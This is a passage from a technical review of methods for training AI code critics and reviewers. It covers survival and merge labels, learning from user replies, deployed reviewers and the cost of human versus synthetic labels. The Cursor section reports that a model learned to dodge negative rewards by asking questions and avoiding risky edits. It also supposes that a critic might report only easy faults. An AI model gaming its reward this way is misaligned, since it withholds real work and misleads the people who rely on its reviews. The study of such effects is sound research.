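| Benchmark results only | 0.48 (merges), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and behaviours | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and behaviours, success means every line survives | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival and behaviours, success means at least half survive | 0.54 | 72.1% |
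| Survival and behaviours, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that real-world data is necessary. The critic trained only on benchmark runs did worse than guessing at predicting real outcomes and worse than random choice at picking solutions. But it was trained on only 4,238 runs, while the other critics were trained on those runs plus about 150,000 segments of real work. The other critics therefore had far more data as well as a different kind.

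Training on real data was also not enough to make a critic better at picking working solutions. The critic that predicted the exact share of surviving lines was trained on the same segments as the best critic, but it picked working solutions no more often than the critic trained only on benchmark data.

OpenHands' summary of the work, *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), calls survival a stronger training signal than merging, comparing an AUC of 0.69 for survival with 0.58 for merges. Both critics had also been trained on o3's labels. Without those labels, the AUCs are 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merges, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,083 and 1,547 test segments. The two AUCs also measure how well the critics predict different outcomes, and one outcome may be easier to predict. Scoring both critics on the same outcome would have been a fairer test.

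Most of the gap between 0.69 and 0.58 therefore appeared when the researchers added o3's labels, which raised the AUC for survival by 0.04 and lowered the AUC for merges by 0.06. They also improved the choice among attempts by 10 points for the survival critic and 15 for the merge critic. This fits the earlier finding that the behaviours are closely related to passing tests. The critics seem to have learned more from these labels about what passes tests than about what people accept.

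The best critic's lead of 15.9 points over random choice may also partly reflect which agent made each attempt. When it chose among four attempts by a single agent, its lead was only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The exact-share critic was slightly better than random for each agent separately but 12.3 points worse than random when the agents' attempts were mixed. This would happen if critics tended to favour one agent's style, which helps if that agent is the stronger one and hurts if it is the weaker one. The comparisons used different numbers of attempts and different issues, so they don't show whether this explanation is correct.

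Over all 500 issues, the best critic raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%. The gain is smaller because no critic can improve the result when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to stop early, accepting the first attempt it scored above 0.5. With the best critic, this took 1.35 attempts on average and beat random choice by 17.7 points. However, even the benchmark-only critic gained 12.9 points this way, though it was worse than random at choosing among finished attempts. The paper doesn't explain why, so the early-stopping result calls for some caution.

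The survival labels were also useful without a critic. The researchers fine-tuned a coding model on equal numbers of segments chosen in three ways:

| Training segments | Issues resolved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 233 |
| Random | 231 |
| Highest critic scores | 239 |
| Every line survived | 252 |

Training on the critic's choices produced a gain of six issues over the untrained model, which is a weak result. Training on observed survival did better, which suggests that what developers kept contained information the critic hadn't learned to predict.

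### Learning from replies and reactions

A user's next message often contains a judgement of the previous answer. A user who replies "It should ignore negatives" is asking for a correction, but is also criticising the faulty summing function. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team collected such messages from senior engineers at the company. A model classified 535,737 rounds of conversation. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the users' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually moved on to the next task without saying they were satisfied.

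The judge also recorded whether each criticism was fair. If a user rejects work that followed the instructions exactly, the reply is negative but the assistant did nothing wrong. Separate labels for negativity and fairness prevent a user's change of mind from looking like a coding error, though both depend on the judge's reading of the conversation.

The Qwen Team trained the coding model directly on the replies, without a critic or reward model. They argue that a fixed reward model would reduce many different wishes to a crude approximation, which a stronger coding model could learn to exploit. Their method is a version of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. This suits real conversations because users rarely see two answers to the same request, so they don't produce preference pairs.

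For each answer, let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began, and let z be a running average of r. The loss is

$$-\lambda_+\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big) \;\text{ for approved answers,} \qquad -\lambda_-\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r-z)\big) \;\text{ for rejected ones}$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, β controls the strength of the preference, and the λs set the weight of each kind of answer. Reducing the loss makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Answers with neutral replies serve as ordinary fine-tuning examples.

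On SWE-bench Verified, a model trained with this method resolved 59.8% of issues, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations. On the company's own benchmark, the method raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. Ignoring the rejected answers lowered the average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because they still contain a lot of good code. The results show that replies are useful for training a coder, but the team didn't train a critic on them.

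Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses while the model is in use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the share of edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They also found that the model had learned to avoid negative rewards by asking questions instead of attempting risky edits, until the researchers changed the reward. A critic rewarded for accepted comments could similarly learn to report only small faults that are easy to fix and leave out difficult ones.

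Cursor's automated reviewer, Bugbot, uses reactions more simply. It turns feedback into written instructions for later reviews of the same project, as Zhao describes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. The feedback includes downvotes, developers' replies and comments from human reviewers about problems that Bugbot missed. The human reviewers' comments are especially valuable because reactions can reveal a false alarm but not a bug that Bugbot never mentioned.

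### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

CriticGPT's contractors judged comments on code that wasn't theirs. OpenAI's later review model, GPT-5-Codex, comments on code for developers who wrote it and are affected by the result. OpenAI trained it specifically to review code and find critical flaws. It can search the whole project, and it runs the code and its tests to check its findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists code review among the real-world tasks used to train a successor to GPT-5-Codex.

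Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 without dedicated training found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the project and could run code. Dedicated training improved the results further, and the trained model made fewer wrong or unimportant comments. They don't describe the training examples or who labelled them, so we can't tell from their account how much human data the training needed.

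They accepted that the reviewer would miss some real faults in order to keep false alarms rare, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Teams can adjust this balance with written instructions, such as asking for more findings on sensitive code.

Inside OpenAI, developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. More than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. These figures suggest that developers find the reviewer useful, but they don't measure accuracy. Codex often helps make the change, so accepting a doubtful suggestion takes little effort. The people who react to a comment may also differ from those who ignore it.

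Real use exposed problems that OpenAI's fixed tests had missed, including inconsistencies in datasets the company had trusted. In a talk on the project, Trębacz explained why such tests are hard to build. The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge review comments struggled to tell whether a comment was correct when they weren't responsible for the code. Even on familiar code, Trębacz had several times thought a comment was wrong and learned only after investigating for an hour that it was right.

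With more computing time, the reviewer may also report faults that aren't on a fixed list of known bugs. The list can't show whether these are real or false alarms, so someone has to investigate. A code author who looks into the reviewer's comments while working on the code can settle the question.

Trębacz sees such responses as a possible training signal and a way to keep testing the reviewer. OpenAI also tracks how often merged changes later need a bug fix. Trębacz and colleagues report a drop but give no figure, and the reviewer may not be its only cause.

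### What counts as an accepted comment

The acceptance rate depends heavily on who measures it and how. When a pull request merges, Cursor uses a model to check whether the final code fixes each reported bug. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments on popular Python projects and counted how often someone on the project had marked the discussion as resolved.

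| Reviewer | Cursor's count | Cynthia and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Cursor's own product ranks first in Cursor's count, while Copilot ranks first in the independent one. The two counts cover different projects and use different measures, so neither ranking is clearly right. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved after deciding to ignore the comment, which would inflate the independent count. Cursor's method avoids that problem, but it relies on a model and can give credit for a fix the developer would have made anyway.

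Unresolved comments are also hard to interpret. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that developers had left open after replying to an agent's comment. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the suggestion but hadn't marked it as resolved. Developers rejected the suggestion as incorrect in only 67. In another 112, the developer had chosen the design on purpose, often for reasons the agent had no access to. Other developers postponed the work or asked someone else to do it.

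A critic trained to treat all 470 comments as bad would therefore learn from at least 114 wrong labels, about a quarter. It would also learn nothing about why a comment failed, although factual errors and missing project knowledge need different fixes. The replies are more informative, but developers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments.

### Why accepted code can be bad and rejected code good

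Whether a pull request is merged depends on more than the quality of its code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents and found clear evidence of a failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. In 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests it examined, a reviewer had asked for changes or made them personally. Using merges as a label would mean giving the agent full credit for that shared work.

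Whether a pull request is accepted also depends on its author's standing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which previous contact with the project and social ties to its maintainers increased acceptance more than including tests did. A critic could learn to predict acceptance from the author's name or a familiar style.

Even maintainers who judge only the code may disagree. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers to review patches without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. LeadDev reports that the maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches included as known-good solutions. Some of the rejections may reflect changed standards, but a single decision to merge or reject is a noisy label.

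Maintainers' judgements still contain information that tests lack. According to LeadDev, maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, depending on the model, compared with 32% of the known-good patches. A critic trained on many such decisions could learn about problems that tests miss.

Users and reviewers also miss bugs. Half of the bugs in CRBugBench had passed human review, so using merges as labels would have marked the faulty code as a success. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a static analyser on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that some had introduced new problems, including severe bugs. A critic that learns only from acceptance gets no training signal to flag flaws that developers routinely overlook, such as the unsafe use of `os.popen` that all three of CodeFavor's annotators preferred.

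Whether a comment is acted on also depends on who reads it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that the least experienced developers acted on AI comments five times as often as the most experienced. They may have had more mistakes to correct, or they may have been less able to recognise bad advice. If the second explanation is right, training on every accepted comment would give too much weight to the developers least able to judge the advice.

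### When developers rely on the critic

Trębacz reports that some developers already treat a clean review as enough evidence that code is safe. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which 46% of developers were often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Such reliance is a problem for training as well as safety, because developers' responses are supposed to show whether the critic is right.

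Suppose 60% of a critic's comments are correct. Developers who check each comment accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so they accept 58% of all comments, and 93% of those are correct. If they instead accept half the comments without checking and check the rest as before, the acceptance rate rises to 79%, but only 72% of the accepted comments are correct. The critic appears to have improved although it hasn't changed, and its training data has become less accurate.

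Human reviewers' comments can show what the critic missed, but they are a useful check only if the reviewers look at the code before reading the critic's findings. If reviewers stop reviewing because they rely on the critic, those comments are lost. Bugs found after merging provide another check, which doesn't depend on whether the author trusted the critic. However, they can take months to appear, and researchers then have to trace each one to the change that caused it.

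## How much human data the methods need and what it costs

Records of what developers accept cost almost nothing to collect, while each of ILF's critiques took a paid annotator nearly half an hour. The table shows how much training data the main methods used.

| Method | Critiques people wrote | Labels from people | Human-written tests | Data made by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILF (Chen and colleagues) | 172 | None | 3 per task | 78 repaired programs |
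| CriticGPT | About 7,300 | About 13,000 rankings | None | About 45,000 critiques |
| Java feedback critic (Kumar, Maarek and colleagues) | None | 425 checks | None | 425 faulty programs with critiques |
| CTRL | None | None | Tests for 18,820 problems, some with inputs from GPT-4 | Critiques generated throughout training |
| Reward models with synthetic critiques (Ye and colleagues) | None | 5,000 pairs | None | 10,000 critiques |
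| CodeFavor | None | 20,641 pairs from commits | None | 41,595 pairs |
| Themis, code pairs | None | About 127,000 pairs from commits | Tests for most of 50,000 pairs | About 93,000 pairs with inserted bugs or security fixes |
| OpenHands critic | None | About 6,000 survival and 9,000 merge labels | Tests for 4,238 benchmark runs | Behaviour labels for 151,837 segments |

The critiques for ILF and CriticGPT are roughly comparable because each explains what is wrong with one short program. CriticGPT's contractors had an easier job, since they described bugs they had just inserted. The commit pairs for CodeFavor and Themis are also comparable, and neither team had to pay programmers for them.

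Most of the other counts are not comparable. Ranking four critiques takes far more effort than leaving a line of code in place, so 13,000 rankings took much more human work than 15,000 survival and merge labels. Once someone has written a test, it can score any number of critiques, so there is no fixed number of tests per critique. The counts of model-made data mostly reflect how much computing each team wanted to pay for.

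### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) to imitate the preferred answers, then used DPO to train them to favour those answers over the rejected ones. The tasks were answering users helpfully and summarising Reddit posts.

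The human pairs for helpfulness came from three public collections. In HelpSteer3, annotators compared answers under written guidelines. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection also contains human comparisons of a chatbot's answers. The third, Stanford Human Preferences, contains preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. The summary pairs came from OpenAI's TL;DR collection.

To make synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a random persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two candidate answers. Qwen-3-32B then compared them 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label.

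The researchers priced a human pair at $1.30, based on an earlier dataset of about 45,000 items for which crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. A synthetic pair cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. At these prices, $100 would buy 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

Another model, gpt-oss-20b, judged quality by comparing each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which gpt-oss-20b picked the trained model's answer.

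Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Scores then levelled off, except for Olmo's, which fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well below $13,000.

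Human data never matched synthetic data on summaries. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 worth of human pairs, compared with 72% for its best synthetic result. Qwen started at 41%, dropped to 20% after training on $300 worth of human pairs, and rose to only 52% at $13,000.

Human data was not always good for training either. Training on the Reddit scores made all three models worse, even after the researchers filtered the data. People upvote comments for being funny or early as well as for being helpful. Using merges as labels for code has a similar weakness.

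Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. For Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below both human and synthetic pairs alone. But the experiment covered a narrow range of mixtures. At the helpfulness prices, 5% of the budget buys about 64,000 synthetic pairs, while the other 95% buys 9,500 human ones. Even 1% of the budget buys more synthetic pairs than the remaining 99% buys human ones. The researchers also set a demanding standard by comparing each mixture with the best score from any synthetic budget.

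### Why this doesn't settle the matter for code critics

The experiment used only the general domain of HelpSteer3, which covers several domains, so it included no code and nobody could check the answers by running them. None of the models learned to find faults.

A model also judged the results. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. That makes it about as reliable as another person on ordinary cases, but models may share preferences that people don't. The judge's instructions for summaries put brevity and clean formatting ahead of coverage, which may have favoured the models trained on synthetic summaries. Those models wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for those trained on human data.

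The results also depend on the starting models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Two of the three could hardly summarise. Some of the early gain from synthetic data probably came from learning what an answer should look like, which takes a few thousand decent examples. A team training a critic today would usually start from a model that already follows instructions, so it might gain less from the first few hundred dollars it spends.

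The largest difference is the price of human feedback. Liu and colleagues used California's minimum wage to estimate that having three developers judge one pair of programs for CodeFavor's benchmark cost $6.10. Few experienced programmers work for minimum wage. Chen and colleagues' annotators cost $23 for 27 minutes' work, or about $51 an hour. At that rate, the total of 23.4 minutes that the three developers spent on each pair would cost about $20.

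| What the money buys | Price of one | Number for $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic helpfulness pair | $0.0102 | About 1.3 million |
| Human pair, general tasks | $1.30 | 10,000 |
| Code pair judged by three developers, at minimum wage | $6.10 | About 2,100 |
| The same code pair, at $51 an hour | About $20 | About 650 |
| Written code critique with a repair | $23 | About 565 |

The budget that bought enough human data to catch up on helpfulness would therefore buy only 565 code critiques. Whether that is enough depends on the method. ILF needed 172 critiques to improve a small coding model, so 565 would be plenty. CriticGPT's dataset contained about 7,300 human critiques, which would cost about $168,000 at the same price, before paying anyone to insert bugs or rank critiques. (The $23 includes a repair that CriticGPT didn't need, so the true figure could be lower.)

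Synthetic data for code can also cost much more than a cent. The bugs that arose while an agent added features took about 2.3 million tokens each. At the price Banerjee and colleagues paid for Qwen-3-32B, each bug would cost between $0.67 and $1.36, about as much as a human pair for general tasks. A bug from a reversed fix, at 17,000 tokens, would cost about a cent or less. For a team that wants realistic bugs, synthetic data may lose much of its price advantage before anyone writes a critique.

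Large AI developers also work with much larger budgets. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as small. Such contracts typically run for about six weeks, and buyers expect to throw away much of the early data while they and the supplier work out the instructions, so the price per label understates what a usable label costs. But even a $500,000 contract is far above the budgets at which synthetic data had its clearest advantage.

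### Studies that vary the human share

Banerjee and colleagues treated human and synthetic data mainly as alternatives. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested what happens when synthetic examples gradually replace human ones in a fixed-size training set. They used four datasets on checking claims against a text and four on answering questions about one, but none involving code. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the synthetic examples, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each mixture.

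Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones usually made little difference to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused a much larger drop. In training sets of 5,000 examples, models did reliably better when 125 examples came from people than when none did. The pattern also appeared when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic data.

One possible explanation is that the human examples taught the model the style of the test, which people had also written. Synthetic answers tended to be longer, and the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which rewards shared wording. Style can't explain the whole effect, because the researchers scored the claim-checking tasks by accuracy. More human data also helped when the training and test examples came from different claim-checking datasets.

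To put a value on human examples, Ashok and May first fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on synthetic data:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

Here x is the number of synthetic examples and y is the score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and measured the new score, y*. Reaching that score with synthetic data alone would take

$$x^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

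examples. The table gives the median number of additional synthetic examples that would match the 200 human ones, and divides it by 200.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 237 | About 1 |
| ROPES (questions) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (claims) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions) | 36,901 | 185 |

The last column also gives the break-even price of a human example, measured in synthetic examples. On WANLI, human data is the better purchase if one human example costs less than 85 synthetic examples. (The paper gives a ratio of 73 for WANLI, but its wording reverses the two prices.) In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, a human pair cost 127 times as much as a synthetic pair. At that ratio, human data would be worth buying only for FairyTaleQA. A $23 code critique costs about 2,300 times as much as a one-cent synthetic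 example, so it would be worth buying only if it were far more useful than any human example in the table.

These ratios are rough because the curve is logarithmic, so a small error in the measured score becomes a large error in the number of examples. For FairyTaleQA, the mean estimate is 281,951, more than seven times the median. The researchers advise against taking the numbers literally. Their "purely synthetic" data also had some human input, since the prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo included human examples.

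A team can also keep the amount of human data small by sending people only the difficult cases. Lambert reports that later research found the best balance by sending a set of challenging comparisons to people and the rest to models. For code, a team could let tests and models label the easy programs and save its $23 human critiques for programs where their labels differ.

### Replacing human material in code

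More recent studies of code have mostly compared human with synthetic material instead of varying the share of human data in small steps. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either human-written or model-written solutions to the same programming problems. The two versions scored within one percentage point of each other on pass@1. But all the experiments in the paper also included 70,000 examples from public collections of programming-contest problems, where people wrote most of the solutions. The result shows that models can supply additional solutions, but not what would happen without any human code.

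Human-written tests were harder to replace with model-written ones. Gureja and colleagues had programmers review 300 Python examples from their synthetic data. Only 21% of the model-written sets of tests were both correct and complete, and another 53.6% were correct but left gaps. Junior programmers then wrote their own tests, which senior programmers reviewed. Almost half of the programs that had failed the model's tests passed the junior programmers' tests. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.07 between the model's tests and the experts' tests, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior programmers' tests.

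These were the simplest model-written tests in the study. When the model writing the tests also saw a candidate solution and looked for untested cases, the resulting data improved the trained model by another three points. Current models would probably write even better tests.

For buggy code, the quantity of synthetic data made up for its shortcomings. *SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) removed the bodies of functions and classes from real Python projects, had a model rewrite them, and kept the new versions that failed at least one of the project's tests. It then compared these bugs with real ones as training data for a 14-billion-parameter model that repairs code. With 1,000 successful repairs from each source, the model trained on synthetic bugs resolved 11.7% of the 300 real issues in SWE-bench Lite, and the one trained on real bugs resolved 11.3%. On a second set of bugs,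 the model trained on real bugs did slightly better, at 19.6% against 17.7%.

Using all their data, the researchers reached 15.3% with 9,459 synthetic bugs and 13% with 2,438 real ones. The difference is about seven issues, so it could be chance, but it fits the fixed-budget result, in which cheap data did better because there was more of it. The synthetic bugs still depended on projects and tests written by people.

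How much synthetic code helps can also depend on the ordinary code it is mixed with. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes adding several kinds of synthetic Python to two collections of existing code and continuing a model's pre-training on the mixtures. Every kind helped with one collection, but only one kind helped with the other. A measurement of how much synthetic data can replace a given amount of human data may therefore not hold for a team with different data.

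### Whether models or people give better labels

Some argue that models now label more reliably than most hired annotators. Lambert writes that models from GPT-4 onwards give much more robust and consistent feedback than earlier ones, and that they have largely replaced people in writing example answers for fine-tuning. For code, the evidence comes mainly from tests with known answers. Developers in the CodeFavor study were worse than models at judging security and efficiency, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by contractors. On the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, OpenAI's o3-mini chose correctly every time at its highest reasoning setting. These models are all old now, so the case is probably stronger today.

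This evidence is strongest for problems with known answers. Researchers can show that a model judges short programs well because they can use tests or a static analyser to determine which program is right. The evidence is weaker for long changes to unfamiliar projects, where even OpenAI's experienced engineers struggled to judge review comments.

The opposing view is that people are still needed for tasks at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the right answer. Lambert also holds this view and points out that leading AI developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This is evidence of what companies do, but they publish little about whether it works. Lambert says no study has examined the balance between human and model feedback across a broad range of tasks.

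Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained general reward models and compared ways of cleaning up a set of preference pairs. Letting models check the labels raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled gave 0.9 points more than model checking alone, with little extra human work. Coding was only one part of the benchmarks, and the researchers suggest their judge models may have been too weak.

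In a second experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a model's notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other models, and had a model run any code. The most useful "human" labels therefore relied on both people and models, with a person making the final decision.

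Lambert offers a rule of thumb that accounts for much of the disagreement: human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have little noise but more bias. Suppose several judges score the same critique. If b is the error they all share, σ is the typical size of their individual errors and n is the number of independent scores, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

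More scores reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose people share no error and have individual errors of size 1, while a model has a shared error of 0.2 and individual errors of 0.3. The expected squared error is 0.1 with ten human scores, 0.04 with 25, and lower still with more. The model's expected squared error approaches 0.04 as scores are added but never goes below it. With the same number of scores from each, the model has the smaller error up to 22 scores, and people have the smaller error from 23 onwards.

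This would explain why gains from synthetic data level off early while gains from human data continue. Banerjee and colleagues also attribute this plateau to the quality of their synthetic data, which came from one small model and one judge. But people can share errors too, as CodeFavor's annotators did over `os.popen`. More programmers with the same gap in their knowledge wouldn't have corrected the label. Someone with security training might have, but would have cost well over $1.30.
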